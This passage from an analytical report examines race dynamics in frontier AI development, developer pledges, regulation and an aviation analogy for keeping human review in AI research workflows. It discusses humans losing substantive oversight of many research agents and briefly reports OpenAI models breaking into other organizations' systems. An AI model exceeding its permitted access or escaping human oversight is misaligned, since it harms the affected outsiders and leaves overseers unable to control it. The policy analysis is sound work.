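Here λ is the effective rate of disaster if the firms race, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow if both race. In an invented example where profits would grow at 20% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, pacing is better for both firms once the disaster rate exceeds 10% a year. Faster safety progress lowers that threshold because it shortens the wait for safety.

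*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simpler game with a similar pattern. A developer whose rival always plays safe earns 59 by doing the same and 121.6(1 − *p*) by always cutting corners, where *p* is the risk of losing everything. Playing safe earns more only if *p* is above about 0.51. Above about 0.92, it earns more even against a rival who cuts corners.

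Those are very high risks. A laboratory that judged its own risk to be much lower would have no selfish reason in this game to keep a safeguard that puts it at a disadvantage. But a gate that saves computing time, or practice that keeps researchers useful, can be worth keeping even if there were no risk of catastrophe.

Restraint also depends on what each firm knows about its rivals. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines firms that can stop developing but cannot restart. If news of a rival's stop travels too slowly, both firms may race forever, and disaster becomes certain. Faster news isn't always better, because a firm that only partly trusts its rival may wait for the rival to stop first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide their internal capabilities until release.

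Secrecy makes the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it generally makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's. Much of the difference comes from whether developers can respond to what they learn. Real developers can, so the later models seem closer to their situation. Research workflows, though, may give competitors little to respond to. A competitor might notice that a laboratory has delayed a release, but it can hardly tell whether the laboratory's reviewers read what they approve.

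*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one careful laboratory could achieve. It models three laboratories during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the takeoff lasts 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months under a common limit on the share of computing used for capability research.

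| | Research share at the other laboratories | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One adopts the common limit alone | 35% | 57% |
| All three adopt it | 0.06% | 6% |

Restraint by one laboratory achieves about 27% of what the common rule does. The 75% figure is an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between rows is more informative than the individual values. Gan's rule limits computing and does not restrict the removal of human review.

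Gan also finds that making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept the same pace. But they would respond by racing faster, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Better human review could have the same side effect if developers take it as a reason to speed up.

### What developers say and do

Anthropic has responded to the review bottleneck partly by having Claude review proposed changes to the company's code before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so automated review clearly adds something to human review. It is also the obvious replacement for human review that has become too slow.

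Anthropic says it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wants several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. It argues that a lone pause would mainly change which developer leads. Gan's model gives this position some support, though rivals in the model do slow down somewhat. However, this is an argument about pausing, and it is a much weaker justification for dropping a gate that delays a two-month training run by a day.

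OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the later system could set its own research questions. That would give it one of the main decisions people at the company still make. OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision, and that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement depends on preserving human control and on democratic choices. It admits it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely.

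OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning shows that a leading developer can accept a delay while competing, but the pause followed a serious incident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed warnings from inside the company some months before its models broke into other organizations' systems. If the report is right, people inside the company had the information but lacked the authority to act on it.

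Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that less human oversight follows directly from what AI companies intend. They want AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, while people read reports, interpret results and try to check that the agents are still on task. She argues that people don't have enough attention to monitor that many agents, so they will depend on AI for information about what is happening. She imagines a research director who receives each new report almost before she has finished the last one, and later receives them well before she has finished.

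Piper is right about human attention, because if the number of agents grows much faster than the number of people, each person will understand a smaller share of the work. Her title goes further than the companies' accounts, which describe human supervision as part of the plan. In its scenario of full self-improvement, Anthropic expects people to put most of their effort into oversight and verification. Total hours of oversight could therefore rise while the share of work that anyone understands falls. Piper also dates the plan to "next spring", but the OpenAI target she quotes is a year later.

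The disagreement is over whether people can still exercise substantive judgment when most of what they know comes from AI-written reports. It is more plausible that they can, at least for a few major decisions, when people independently reproduce results and the reports copy numbers directly from results files. Neither company has shown that this approach works at the scale Piper describes.

Some developers now want rules on how fast AI advances. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began the current debate with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies must slow capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms. Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier,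 Part 2* (2026), sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement (Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

A speed limit would change the calculation at the start of this section. If no developer could go faster than five times the original pace, a laboratory with *k* = 10 could reach that limit with all its human steps in place, so it would lose nothing by keeping them. The limit would have to bind foreign developers too, or they would gain the advantage. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

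### Which rules reach research workflows

Most AI rules apply when a product reaches the public, by which time the research decisions are over.

| Measure | What it covers | Does it require human decisions in research? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | No, AI research is not on the list |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Evaluating and reducing serious risks from the most capable models on the EU market | No |
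| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from large developers' models, including from internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Government access to advanced models before release | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Monitoring during training and deployment, with audits | No |

The EU AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its duties for the most capable general-purpose models can still affect development, because providers must assess risks that arise during training. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, because the preamble can be read as treating purely internal use as outside the market.

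SB 53 comes closest to regulating the workflows themselves. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of these risks. The law protects employees who report such dangers, which gives some authority to a researcher whose objection the company has ignored. But a developer could comply even if its reviewers approved everything without reading it, as long as it had not promised otherwise.

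The state laws may not last. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes a task force that the US Justice Department set up in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws. The federal measure in the table, the June order, asks for only a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

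The White House accord, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, covers more of the research process. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. An auditor could reasonably ask whether the people approving training runs understand them, but nothing requires auditors to ask this, and the accord creates no legal duties. Basu reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". Gan points out that it leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes.

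### Reviewers, agreements, customers and courts

Outside reviewers could learn things that a published policy doesn't show, such as how many planted errors a company's own reviewers catch, or how often anyone refuses approval at a gate. Amodei's principles include placing evaluators inside a company with access like an employee's, which would make this much easier to find out. But a company can usually stop inviting reviewers unless a law requires it to let them in.

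Developers could also agree among themselves on human review. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats responsible development as a collective action problem, in which companies would prefer lower risks but each has a reason to underinvest in reducing them. OpenAI has supported shared safety principles and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics" since its recommendations of November 2025. Compliance would be hard to verify. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and careless approval is easier still to hide. An agreement would probably need outside evaluators to check it. Developers might also need legal advice, since Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

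Customers might punish developers that cut corners. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe one may be found out, in which case nobody uses its product that round. Take two developers and ignore any direct cost of safety. If skipping safeguards makes one of them *s* times as fast, it gains nothing when its chance of exposure is at least

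(*s* − 1)/(2*s*).

With the speed advantages from the earlier calculation, the required chance is 4.5% at *k* = 2, 24% at *k* = 10 and 45% at *k* = 100. These figures leave out the prize for winning the whole race, which would raise the required chance. Customers are unlikely to provide anything close to 24%, because they can see when a product fails but not whether someone understood the experiments behind it.

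Courts can demand those records after an accident. In a negligence case, a log full of approvals that took four seconds each could seriously damage a developer. Showing that every competitor did the same would not necessarily help. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though few tugs carried them. But liability mostly matters when a mistake harms outsiders. If filter B only wastes a training run, nobody outside the developer has a reason to sue.

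### Two pilots in the cockpit

Amodei regards the state laws as transparency measures and wants binding rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Aviation is an encouraging precedent because its rules have kept people in the cockpit long after automation took over most of the flying. American airline flights must have at least two pilots, however capable the autopilot, so no airline can undercut its competitors by avoiding the expense of the second.

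The requirement has changed before, when many large airliners carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets. The main pilots' union disagreed, but the engineer's job gradually disappeared. The current dispute is over letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests. Supporters expect lower costs and better-rested crews. Pilots' unions object that a lone pilot may fall ill or make a mistake with nobody there to notice. A study for the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

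Aviation's most useful lesson for AI seems to be where it places the burden of proof. Airlines have to keep the second pilot until someone shows that flying with only one is safe enough. In AI research, a laboratory can remove a human step whenever it likes, and anyone who objects has to show that the step was useful.

Aviation faces different economic pressure, though. A second pilot adds to the wage bill but doesn't lengthen the flight. A blocking step in research delays the work, and the same delay holds up more work as the agents improve. Aviation therefore shows that a rule can survive when its burden is steady, but it provides much less evidence about a burden that keeps growing.

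Enforcement would also be harder. An inspector could check that two researchers had signed off on a training run as easily as counting the pilots in a cockpit, but the signatures wouldn't show that either researcher understood the run. Aviation regulators also require airline pilots to pass regular skill checks, often in a simulator. A regulator that wanted researchers to understand the AI research they approve would need a comparable test, perhaps using planted errors.
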